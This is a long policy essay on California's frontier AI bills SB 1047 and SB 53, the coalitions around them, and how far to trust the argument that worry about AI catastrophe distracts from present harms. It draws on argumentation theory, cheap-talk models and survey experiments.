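*SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the organisations that had registered a position on the bill by June of that year. Many of the supporters were AI safety groups and start-ups, but they also included the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Oakland Privacy offered support if legislators amended the bill.

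The opponents were all business groups, from TechNet to the Flasher Barricade Association. None of them worked mainly on discrimination, deepfakes or children's safety, but one of them, CalChamber, later quoted Zoe Lofgren's complaint that the bill neglected such harms. The people who worked on those harms had supported the bill, asked for changes or not registered a position.

DAIR, the AI Now Institute (a critic of the industry) and the ACLU do not appear on the list. Their absence shows little, because DAIR and AI Now are research institutes and any of the three could have expressed a view without registering it.

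More support for SB 1047 arrived in September, after the bill had passed. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) published letters from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women. SAG-AFTRA's members had suffered from deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses, neither of which the bill covered. The union said these harms were why it took AI's dangers seriously, and called the bill "a measured first step".

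NOW argued that the catastrophes experts warned about "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". Whittaker had made the same point about present harms. NOW's claim is plausible for a cyberattack on hospitals or the power grid, because people with less money find it harder to cope without either, but it wouldn't apply to an event that killed everyone.

Christian Nunes, NOW's president, told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. NOW had already supported bans on non-consensual deepfakes, and SAG-AFTRA had endorsed a bill on digital replicas that was then on Newsom's desk. Both organisations were therefore asking for both harm-focused rules and a frontier rule. The signers of a letter from that September, available from the voice actors' association NAVA (2025), did the same when they urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 and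 AB 2013, the law on disclosing training data, but he signed only AB 2013.

In August, The Nation (2024) answered the distraction argument. California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them on the harms that critics accused SB 1047 of neglecting. The article argued that rejecting SB 1047 for that reason was like rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods. The comparison works if the legislature has time for both bills.

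SB 1047's whistleblower protections also connected it to the ethics researchers. According to The Markup, Google employees spoke out in 2021 after the company fired the leaders of its ethical AI team. Three years later, the bill offered protection to whistleblowers who reported violations or critical harm. That would have done little for Timnit Gebru, whose dispute with Google was over a research paper.

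### The coalition behind SB 53

After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters considered a broader alliance. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a sceptical newsletter post, quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin asking whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" for a single large AI bill. The post's author thought this might unite them with unions and "tech 'ethics' activists" behind much heavier regulation.

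SB 53 produced the alliance without the heavier regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the state's labour federation, SEIU California, TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media as supporters, alongside the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic. The bill kept a plan for CalCompute and reserved seats for labour organisations, and for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, on the body that would design it. Those seats gave these groups a reason unrelated to catastrophe to support the bill.

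| Organisation | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Preemption letters of May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Not listed | Not listed | Signed |
| AI Now Institute | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Supported | Not listed |
| SEIU California | Supported | Supported | Signed |
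| SAG-AFTRA | Supported | Not listed | Not listed, but signed a similar letter in November |
| NOW | Supported | Not listed | Signed |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Supported | Signed |
| Encode, a youth-led AI group | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored | Signed |

Some of SB 53's supporters also worked for harm-focused rules that year. Common Sense Media, NOW's California branch and several unions were among the signers of a letter backing AB 1018, California's bill on automated decisions (EPIC, 2025). Common Sense Media was thus able to support both kinds of rule in one session. SB 53 became law while AB 1018 stalled, which fits the distraction argument but also fits the simpler explanation that AB 1018 would have affected far more businesses and so had more opponents.

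CalChamber had changed its argument by then. In a joint letter with TechNet and another trade group, it objected that SB 53 exempted smaller developers and so failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The letter also asked for lower penalties and 60 days to fix violations.

### Joint letters against preemption

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws brought the two sides closer together than any single bill had. On 19 May 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress sent House leaders a letter titled *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. DAIR, the research institute Data & Society, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and many unions signed it. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for frontier rules, also signed.

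The letter is mostly about present harms, including biased medical decisions, sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, and deepfakes of women and girls. But the signers also warned that AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. DAIR therefore signed a letter that cited two of SB 1047's critical harms as reasons to keep state laws. One clause in a coalition letter is weak evidence of what DAIR thinks about bioweapons, but it shows that DAIR was willing to work with people who worry about them.

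The signers also answered those who wanted to rely on existing law, arguing that the moratorium would make it almost impossible to learn enough about AI systems to enforce general laws, such as those on discrimination. Derek Mobley's difficulty in getting evidence from Workday suggests that they were right to worry.

The coalition's members said they expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill, but wrote that on the moratorium "we are united". Nearly the same organisations wrote to the Senate in June, when Demand Progress objected that a new version tied broadband money to the moratorium, which it called "budgetary blackmail". In July, after the Senate removed the moratorium, Demand Progress sent President Trump another letter against preemption.

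They continued their opposition as the proposals returned. In November 2025 more than 250 organisations opposed a ban on state AI laws in a defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reports that SEIU, Public Citizen and others later signed a letter against legislation by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

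Groups that want discrimination rules and groups that want frontier AI rules can oppose preemption together more easily than they can agree on a law. Both lose if Congress overrides the states, so neither has to give anything up to sign a letter against it. The letters are good evidence that the groups saw a common opponent, but much weaker evidence that they would willingly share legislative time.

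### AlgorithmWatch's revised argument

AlgorithmWatch has tried to keep what is sound in the distraction argument without dismissing catastrophe. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give three main reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) should not be the sole focus:

1. **Determinism.** People treat AGI as certain to arrive, when whether and how companies build it is itself a policy choice.
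2. **False precision.** Estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements, but people put them into calculations as if they were measured frequencies.
3. **False neutrality.** Such calculations can count lives but not dignity or rights, so they favour one kind of ethics while looking impartial.

On precision, they quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in July 2024 that for existential risk from AI "there is no reference class", meaning no set of similar past events to count. That is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 5 percent, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is sure the risk is negligible. AlgorithmWatch seems to accept this, since it asks for "robust guardrails for the uncertain future".

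The paper also gives specific evidence that concern with catastrophe attracts money and access. It reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship funded by the foundation placed a staff member in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators who led Schumer's forums. This is more evidence than most versions of the argument offer, but it doesn't show that a bill on discrimination failed because of the fellowship, or that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

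Loi and colleagues write that longtermist ethics focuses on risks that do not threaten current business models. But rules against those risks can be expensive, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047 in California. Loi and colleagues also think genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate. Judging by the preemption letters, organisations can work together without settling that dispute.

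The revised argument is much harder to borrow than the 2023 versions. The paper says that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance", and says in a footnote that Anthropic and OpenAI are right to prioritise tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An opponent of SB 1047 could not use that footnote to dismiss the bill's concerns as science fiction.

### Did the researchers supply the language?

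One can criticise the ethics researchers for giving the industry its arguments. In July 2023 ABC News quoted Yann LeCun of Meta calling fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Directly afterwards, it quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute calling much of the discussion "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Her institute reposted the passage in *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). A reader could not tell from the two quotations that they came from a company and one of its critics.

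A year later CalChamber quoted Lofgren's letter against SB 1047, which had cited a paper led by Kapoor. Kapoor had no say in that.

The researchers can reply that they are not responsible for how others use a sound claim. If hiring software treats applicants unfairly, that is true whether or not it helps an investor's case, and a researcher who kept quiet for fear of being quoted would be failing those applicants. Gebru and her colleagues also called for regulation in their 2023 statement, but those who borrowed their argument left that out.

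This is a good answer to the charge that AI ethics researchers are to blame, but it is a less complete guide to what they could do next, because correcting a misuse is easier than preventing one. When a lobby group uses a researcher's findings against a bill, the researcher can write to the legislature and say which rules the findings do support. SAG-AFTRA and NOW did something similar when they backed SB 1047 while asking for laws on deepfakes.

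The wording of the argument also affects how easily others can misuse it. Opponents of frontier rules can use "catastrophe is hype" without having to support any other rules, while AlgorithmWatch's version includes demands for guardrails. The risk of misuse is no reason for Bender and Hanna to adopt AlgorithmWatch's version if they think theirs is true, but their case against frontier rules depends heavily on whether AI is as overhyped as they believe.

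## Should opportunistic use lower trust in an argument?

Opportunistic use of the distraction argument doesn't make its claim any less likely to be true. It can be a good reason to discount the word of the people who use it that way. It is a better reason to doubt that dropping a frontier bill will bring the action on present harms that they promise. A lawmaker who hears the argument therefore has three separate questions to answer:

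1. Is the claim true?
2. Does this speaker's endorsement count as evidence for it?
3. Will acting on the argument produce what it promises?

The argument's most contested step is the claim that concern with catastrophe crowds out action on present harms. An investor's record on discrimination bills doesn't affect whether that claim is true. It matters somewhat for deciding how far to trust the investor's word on it, and a great deal for predicting what the investor will do once the frontier bill fails.

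### Is the claim true?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study found that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, nor would her courage have made it right if she had lost campaign donations by taking it.

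The reason is that an unreliable source differs from one that is reliably wrong. Klement points out that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. Learning that a belief came from an eight-ball, or from wishful thinking, removes a reason to hold it but gives no reason to believe the opposite unless the source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. An investor who calls catastrophe a distraction whenever that is profitable will say it whether or not it is true.

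Klement allows an exception for arguments that themselves rest on who believes something. Suppose someone argues that ethics researchers, investors and members of Congress agree on almost nothing else, so their shared claim that catastrophe is a distraction must have some merit. A critic can fairly reply that they agree because investors found the argument useful and trade groups copied it from a congresswoman's letter. This reply defeats the inference from agreement, but it gives no reason to think the claim is false.

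An ad hominem argument attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, distinguish several kinds. Two are common in disputes about AI. Critics may charge a speaker with bias because the speaker's view fits their interests suspiciously well, or make a circumstantial ad hominem argument because the view clashes with the speaker's own conduct. People who borrow the distraction argument can face both charges if they also profit when frontier rules are defeated.

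Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who catalogued everyday forms of argument, thought such charges were sometimes fair. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) uses the example of a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child would be wrong to decide that her argument is worthless, because the evidence about smoking and lungs is the same whoever presents it, but he could reasonably doubt that she means what she says.

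Walton lists four questions for judging a circumstantial ad hominem. CalChamber is a good case to apply them to because it repeated Zoe Lofgren's complaint that harms such as job losses were being neglected, and later led the opposition to SB 947, the bill on automated dismissals.

- **Do the words and the conduct really conflict?** Partly. A worker whom software dismisses is not quite the same as a worker whom software replaces, though both are present harms at work.
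- **Can the speaker explain the conflict?** Perhaps. CalChamber said that SB 947's definitions were too broad, which is an objection to one text and not to every rule on such harms.
- **Does the argument depend on the speaker's credibility?** It doesn't where it concerns the contents of SB 1047, which anyone can read. It does if CalChamber meant to imply that it would welcome rules on the neglected harms.
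- **Is the conclusion that the speaker is less credible, or that the claim is false?** CalChamber's record supports only the conclusion that it is less credible.

The setting matters too. According to a *Book Review* (2001) of three of Walton's works, he thought a lawyer could reasonably attack a witness's testimony as biased, but a scientific discussion should not be about the researchers' morals. A jury often has to rely on a witness's word, while scientists can examine the evidence for themselves.

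Witnesses at a legislative hearing make both arguments that legislators can check and claims that most legislators can't check themselves. If a witness argues that a bill's cost threshold will catch small firms, senators can check the figures, and the witness's interests hardly matter. But when Martin Casado told senators that the industry had solved the problem of explaining its models' results, most of them could only take his word for it or ask another expert, and his interests were a good reason to ask.

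Even so, bias is only a reason to examine an argument more closely. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* describes a 2005 talk on climate change whose speaker pointed out that most critics of climate predictions had backers who stood to lose from new policies. When the paper's author later asked him about this, the speaker agreed that he had meant it as a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments very carefully. He had not offered it as proof that they were wrong.

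### Does the speaker's word count as evidence?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Such a statement may still be true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a well-informed adviser sends a message to a decision-maker, whose action then affects them both. In this model, the message can convey more when the two have more similar preferences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while one whose gain is always the listener's loss can convey nothing useful.

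Most lobbying falls between those extremes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right strictness for a rule could be anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. A lobbyist knows the right value but always wants the rule to be 1 point laxer. The legislator can't trust an exact figure, because a lobbyist who expected to be believed would subtract a point. But the lobbyist can credibly say whether the right value is above or below 7:

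1. If the lobbyist says "below 7", the legislator chooses the middle of that range, 3.5. If the lobbyist says "above 7", the legislator chooses 8.5.
2. When the right value is exactly 7, the lobbyist wants 6. Both choices are 2.5 points away from 6, so neither message has an advantage.
3. When the right value is lower than 7, the lobbyist prefers 3.5, and when it is higher, the lobbyist prefers 8.5. Telling the truth therefore pays in both cases.

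In Sobel and Crawford's model, the lobbyist could not credibly send a more precise message with this much disagreement. If the lobbyist wanted a rule at least 2.5 points laxer than the legislator did, the legislator could learn nothing from the lobbyist.

The same speaker can therefore be worth hearing on one subject and not on another. An investor whose companies lose money to voice-cloning fraud wants much the same thing as a lawmaker trying to stop it. Their interests overlap less on a rule that would require those companies to test their hiring software for bias.

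How much a statement should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false. The figures in this table are invented, and the listener starts out thinking the claim is 50 percent likely to be true.

| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if the claim is true | Chance of saying it if the claim is false | Listener's belief in the claim afterwards |
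|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested researcher asserts the claim | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Investor asserts the claim | 90% | 85% | About 51% |
| Investor publicly denies the claim | 1% | 5% | About 17% |

Suppose there are 200 cases, and the claim is true in 100 of them. The researcher asserts it in 60 of the true cases and 20 of the false ones, so 60 of the researcher's 80 assertions are true, which gives the 75 percent. The investor asserts it in 90 of the true cases and 85 of the false ones, so 90 of the investor's 175 assertions are true.

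The investor's word is almost no evidence for the claim, because the investor would probably have made the claim whether or not it was true, but it isn't evidence against it either. A listener who started at 50 percent confidence would drop below that only if the investor were more likely to make the claim when it was false, and a financial interest gives no reason to expect that.

The table's last row is a statement against interest. An investor who stands to gain from the distraction argument would rarely deny it in public, so a denial is strong evidence. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) takes this idea from a 1985 model by Calvert and applies it to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader a warning that a neutral adviser couldn't have given. Similarly, the American rule of evidence headed *Statement Against Interest* lets courts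 admit some second-hand statements so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that reasonable people would have made them only if they believed the statements were true.

Concessions deserve more attention than they usually get. When Matt Perault of a16z conceded that existing law might not be enough, he weakened his own case against new statutes, so his remark is better evidence than most of what either side says about the other.

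Actions can also be informative when they are costly signals, meaning that someone who doesn't mean them has more to lose by taking them. For example, a trade group that opposes rules on biased hiring has more to lose by lobbying for one than a group that wants such rules, because the lobbying makes an unwelcome law more likely. Spending a lot of money isn't enough by itself to support an argument. Investors who gave millions to a super PAC showed how much they wanted their policy, but they might have wanted it just as much if the distraction argument were false.

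### When should confidence fall?

Learning that some speakers used the argument opportunistically should lower a listener's confidence if that confidence rested partly on them. Suppose a legislative aide has heard the claim from one researcher and three investors, and has treated all four as disinterested and independent. On the invented figures above, each would triple the odds that the claim is true, raising the aide's confidence from 50 percent to about 99 percent. If the aide uses the figures for investors instead, the aide's confidence rises only to 78 percent. If the investors also all took the claim from the same memo, they count as one source, and the result is 76 percent.

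That is a large drop, but it corrects the aide's mistake and stops just above the 75 percent that the researcher's word alone supports. A reader could easily have made a similar mistake in August 2024, when two chambers of commerce repeated Lofgren's argument, by counting three endorsements instead of one argument that two groups liked.

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) extend the cheap talk model to a decision-maker with two advisers. They find that if both advisers lean the same way, also hearing the more biased one adds nothing. If they lean in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, unless both are extremists, in which case the decision-maker learns nothing from either. The model assumes the advisers know exactly the same facts, which real lobbyists don't, so a second trade group may still bring a useful example. But a committee with room for two witnesses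 will usually learn more from a trade group and a union than from two trade groups.

Confidence should also fall when a speaker could easily have produced better evidence but didn't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so speakers can withhold it but cannot lie. If a bill on present harms lost its hearing to a bill on frontier AI, that would be verifiable evidence, because committee agendas and votes are public. A firm with policy staff and a research budget could look for such a bill and would have good reason to publicise it.

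Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a firm would produce a documented case 50 percent of the time if the claim were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. If the firm campaigns for a year and produces nothing, a listener who gave the claim a 50 percent chance should lower that to about 36 percent. The drop should be smaller if the firm probably never looked for a case, as when legislators accept the claim without asking for one. It should be smaller still if the person making the claim is an academic with no staff. In the campaign over SB 1047, neither Lofgren nor Anjney Midha named a bill that had lost out, but Midha's firm had far more money than Lofgren to spend looking for one.

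### Will dropping a frontier bill help?

A lawmaker's decision about whether to drop a frontier AI bill should depend on whether dropping it would help a particular harm-focused bill, and by how much. The lawmaker can often judge that without knowing whether concern with catastrophe crowds out other concerns in general.

Let F and H be the values the lawmaker places on the frontier bill and the harm-focused bill, measured on the same scale. Suppose the frontier bill will pass unless the lawmaker drops it. If the lawmaker keeps it, the expected value is F plus H times the harm-focused bill's chance of passing. If the lawmaker drops it, the expected value is H times the new chance. Dropping the frontier bill is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the harm-focused bill's chance of passing by more than F/H.

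With F = 10 and H = 40, the increase has to exceed 25 percentage points. If the harm-focused bill has a 30 percent chance while the frontier bill is alive, the lawmaker's expected value is 10 + 0.30 × 40 = 22. Dropping the frontier bill does better only if it raises that chance above 55 percent, because 0.55 × 40 is also 22. If the chance rose only to 40 percent, the expected value would be 0.40 × 40 = 16.

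Several things follow from the rule:

- If the harm-focused bill already has a 75 percent chance or better, dropping a frontier bill with these values can't be worthwhile, because there isn't enough room for improvement.
- If the frontier bill is worth at least as much as the harm-focused one, no increase is large enough.
- If the frontier bill has only an even chance of passing, its expected value is halved, and so is the required increase, to 12.5 points.
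- If the frontier bill does more harm than good, the lawmaker should oppose it anyway and doesn't need the distraction argument.

The speaker's conduct matters much more here than it did to the truth of the claim, because the increase depends on what people do after the frontier bill is gone. An increase of 25 points may be realistic if the groups that fought the frontier bill then lobby for the harm-focused bill, but that bill's chance may even fall if they oppose it too. Anyone who believes that legislators have limited attention should expect the same of lobbyists, and a trade association that no longer has to fight a frontier bill can put more work into fighting a discrimination bill.

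A lawmaker can avoid some of this guesswork by putting the harm-focused bill to a vote first and keeping the frontier bill pending until then. People who sincerely want the harm-focused bill lose little under this order, while those who only want to defeat the frontier bill have to decide whether to help pass the other one.

The rule needs values for F and H, but nobody can measure either. F depends mostly on a small chance of an enormous loss, so people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe will also disagree about F. They can use the rule only to see how much their disagreement matters. H depends on whether anyone will enforce the law.

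The rule also compares only two bills, while a frontier bill might slightly delay many others. If dropping it raised the chances of five bills worth 40 each by 6 points apiece, the gain would be 12, more than the 10 lost. But a frontier bill can help the bills it supposedly competes with by giving unions and safety groups a reason to work together, as SB 53 did. Legislators can also narrow a bill instead of dropping it, or bring it back the following year. Finally, adding up values doesn't show who bears the losses. A lawmaker may reasonably give extra weight to people whom a biased system has already harmed, or to people who would have no chance to recover from a catastrophe.

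### Do the same tests work for catastrophe arguments?

Some people who warn of catastrophe also have something to gain, and their warnings call for the same skepticism. Suppose the head of an AI company would warn of a danger 70 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because a warning also makes the product sound powerful. A listener who thought the danger was 50 percent likely to be real should raise that estimate to only about 54 percent after hearing the warning. The same warning deserves more weight from an engineer who gives up a well-paid job to make it, unless it leads to an equally good job elsewhere.

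AI executives face what Krabbe and Walton call the Houtlosser Dilemma. Their example is Wilma, a coal company director in a discussion of acid rain. If she says the problem is exaggerated, others can accuse her of bias. If she says it is serious, they can ask why she works for a company that causes it. Likewise, critics can accuse an AI executive who calls the technology safe of protecting sales, and they can ask one who calls it dangerous why the company is building it.

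Both questions are fair, but treating them as refutations would exclude some of the best-informed people from the discussion, whatever they said. Krabbe and Walton would let the charge shift the burden of proof to Wilma and then give her a chance to meet it, for instance by citing an investigation by an independent agency. Similarly, an AI company could publish the test results behind its warning and let outsiders repeat the tests.

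People rarely apply such standards evenly. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) observes how easily people switch between trusting those most affected by a policy, because they understand it, and distrusting them, because they have a stake in it. A job applicant rejected by hiring software has both a stake and first-hand knowledge, as does an engineer at a frontier laboratory, so an advocate can call either of them an expert or a partisan as needed. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* argues that people need principled methods for assessing bias, in themselves as well as in others. A simple method is to ask, before discounting a speaker, whether one would discount an ally with the same interests and record.

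The lawmaker's rule also works in reverse, and which bill it favours depends on the values assigned to them. Someone who wants to drop a harm-focused bill to make room for a frontier bill has to show that this would raise the frontier bill's chance of passing by more than H/F. With the values above, that is 400 percentage points, which is impossible. If the frontier bill were worth 40 and the harm-focused bill 10, the required increase would be 25 points, and dropping the frontier bill to make room for the harm-focused one could not be justified.

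### Is this guilt by association?

Someone could object that tracing who has borrowed the distraction argument tarnishes the researchers who made it in good faith. The *Book Review* describes the kind of reasoning this objection warns against, in which a person belongs to or has links to a group that deserves condemnation, so they are bad, and so nobody should accept their argument.

Under the tests above, a listener judges each speaker by that speaker's own incentives and conduct, not by who else uses the argument. Timnit Gebru doesn't become more likely to say something false when an investor quotes her, so listeners should trust her as much as they did before. It would be guilt by association to distrust her because investors found her argument useful, or to distrust a start-up founder solely because the founder and a16z both opposed SB 1047.

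A link does matter if it changes what a speaker is likely to say. Suppose the researcher in the table depended on the investor for funding, and so would assert the claim 50 percent of the time if it were false, rather than 20 percent. Her assertion would then raise a listener's belief to about 55 percent, not 75. If she only shared the investor's opinion, the figure would stay at 75 percent.

### What to ask a speaker

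A lawmaker or journalist who has only a few minutes with a speaker can still check a lot, using much the same questions for both sides.

| For someone who calls catastrophe a distraction | For someone who warns of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Which harm-focused bill do you support now, and where have you said so in writing? | Which frontier bill do you support now, and where have you said so in writing? |
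| Would that bill impose duties on you, your members or your funders? | Would that bill impose duties on you, your members or your funders? |
| Which bill on present harms lost time or votes to a frontier bill? | Which incident or test result supports the warning, and who else has checked it? |
| Did you find this evidence yourself, or are you repeating someone else? | Did you find this evidence yourself, or are you repeating someone else? |
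| Would you stop opposing the frontier bill if the harm-focused bill passed first? | Would you still support the frontier bill if it cost you more than your rivals? |

The question about a current bill is the most useful, because a specific answer is easy to check. A speaker can call for "smart regulation" without committing to anything, but a letter in a committee's file is a public record that the speaker can be held to. A speaker can still name a bill that has no chance of passing, or one that binds only other people, so the question about duties comes next.

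Some honest speakers won't be able to name a bill. A professor, for example, may never have read one, and it is fair for them to describe the kind of rule they want instead. Someone who thinks existing law is enough should be able to say which agency enforces it, whether that agency is bringing cases, and whether they have asked for the agency to have the money and authority to do so.

A speaker who does badly on all of these questions may still be right that concern about catastrophe crowds out other work. But a lawmaker would need evidence from someone else before dropping a bill on those grounds.

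## What does evidence independent of the speakers show?

Independent evidence weakens both factual premises of the distraction argument, though not equally. Reading about AI catastrophe doesn't seem to make people care less about present harms, but it is still unclear whether attention to catastrophe diverts legislators' time or funders' money from them. The claim that severe risks are hypothetical was defensible in 2024. It is now wrong for hacking and weaker for biological weapons, although no AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 addressed.

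### Does reading about extinction lower concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. All were American except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

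Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely it was to cause them within ten years, or how significant they would be. If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, participants who read the warnings should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
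|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-value allows for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and a result conventionally counts as statistically significant when this value is below 0.05. Only one of the seven results is significant, and it goes against the distraction argument, since people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harms. The result that most favors the argument, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just misses significance and did not recur in the third.

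The third experiment detected no effect on perceived impact, and it was also large enough for that result to be informative. Judging from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true change is probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so five headlines about extinction are unlikely to lower the perceived impact of present harms by much.

But reading five headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause *existential* harm by only 0.25 to 0.28 points on the five-point scale, and such a small increase in one worry is unlikely to displace another. Each person also took part only once, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also give every harm the top rating, so the ratings didn't force them to choose. The first two experiments also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but the article's test of the distraction hypothesis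 uses the ratings. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the article's title does, saying only that debate about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public on AI, report a compatible result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They think campaigns centred on extinction have failed to produce lasting engagement. If so, those campaigns are unlikely to have pushed present harms out of the public's mind, though they may have had a different effect in legislatures.

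### Does talk of catastrophe cost time, money or press attention?

Legislatures, foundations and newspapers have to choose between issues, because a committee has a fixed number of hearing days and an editor has one front page. Hoes and Gilardi measured how people respond to headlines, not how institutions make these choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

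Swoboda and colleagues ask whether a supposed effect on institutions happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. They grant that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms. But that would answer only the last question. Executives had reasons to resist regulation before anyone asked them about extinction, so a critic would still have to show that talk of existential risk gave them influence they would otherwise have lacked.

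Counting the frontier and harm-focused laws passed from 2024 to 2026 also would not show whether frontier bills displace harm-focused laws. Suppose a legislature passes 10 harm-focused laws and no frontier law in one year. Public interest in AI then doubles, and the legislature would have passed 20 harm-focused laws the next year. But a frontier bill takes up so many hearings that the legislature passes only 14, plus the frontier law. Both counts have risen, so anyone looking at the totals would conclude that the frontier bill displaced nothing, even though it prevented six harm-focused laws.

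The same problem affects places where both kinds of law changed in the same direction, such as California in 2026, when both became stricter, and Washington in 2025, when both became weaker. A third factor, such as a governor's politics or a change of president, can affect both at once and hide a smaller effect of one on the other. A count also gives every law the same weight, so one of the 18 AI bills that Newsom signed in 2024, which mainly defined the term "AI", would count as much as a ban on automated dismissals.

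Committee calendars would provide a better test. A researcher could find a date when an incident suddenly pushed frontier bills up the agenda, then check whether harm-focused bills already waiting in the same committee lost hearings compared with similar bills in other committees. The incidents of 2026 may provide such a date for the legislative sessions that begin in January 2027. Until somebody does this, crowding out in legislatures is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Opponents of a frontier bill shouldn't state it as a fact, and supporters shouldn't cite Hoes and Gilardi as having refuted it.

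### What was known in 2024?

When Midha called the risks behind SB 1047 largely science fiction, he was repeating a common view. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously, reports that a 2023 Washington Post piece called existential risk "a purely hypothetical risk" derived from thought experiments. Evidence from human participants was thin. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that public studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology had mostly tested planning on paper and looking up information rather than laboratory work.

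A House of Lords committee took a more careful position in early 2024, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyberattacks. But it would not rule out catastrophe, because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and uncontrollably and there were no early-warning indicators. That was a reasonable summary of the evidence, and it did not support dismissing a bill about cyberattacks and weapons as science fiction.

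### Hacking

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers are using software designed to test an organisation's defences. The software directs AI agents that search exhaustively for weaknesses, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October.

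The NCSC sells no AI and took no part in the fight over SB 1047, so its assessment is more credible here than a laboratory's or an investor's. The change was recent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. An opponent of frontier rules could have cited that in good faith at the time, but it was out of date three weeks later.

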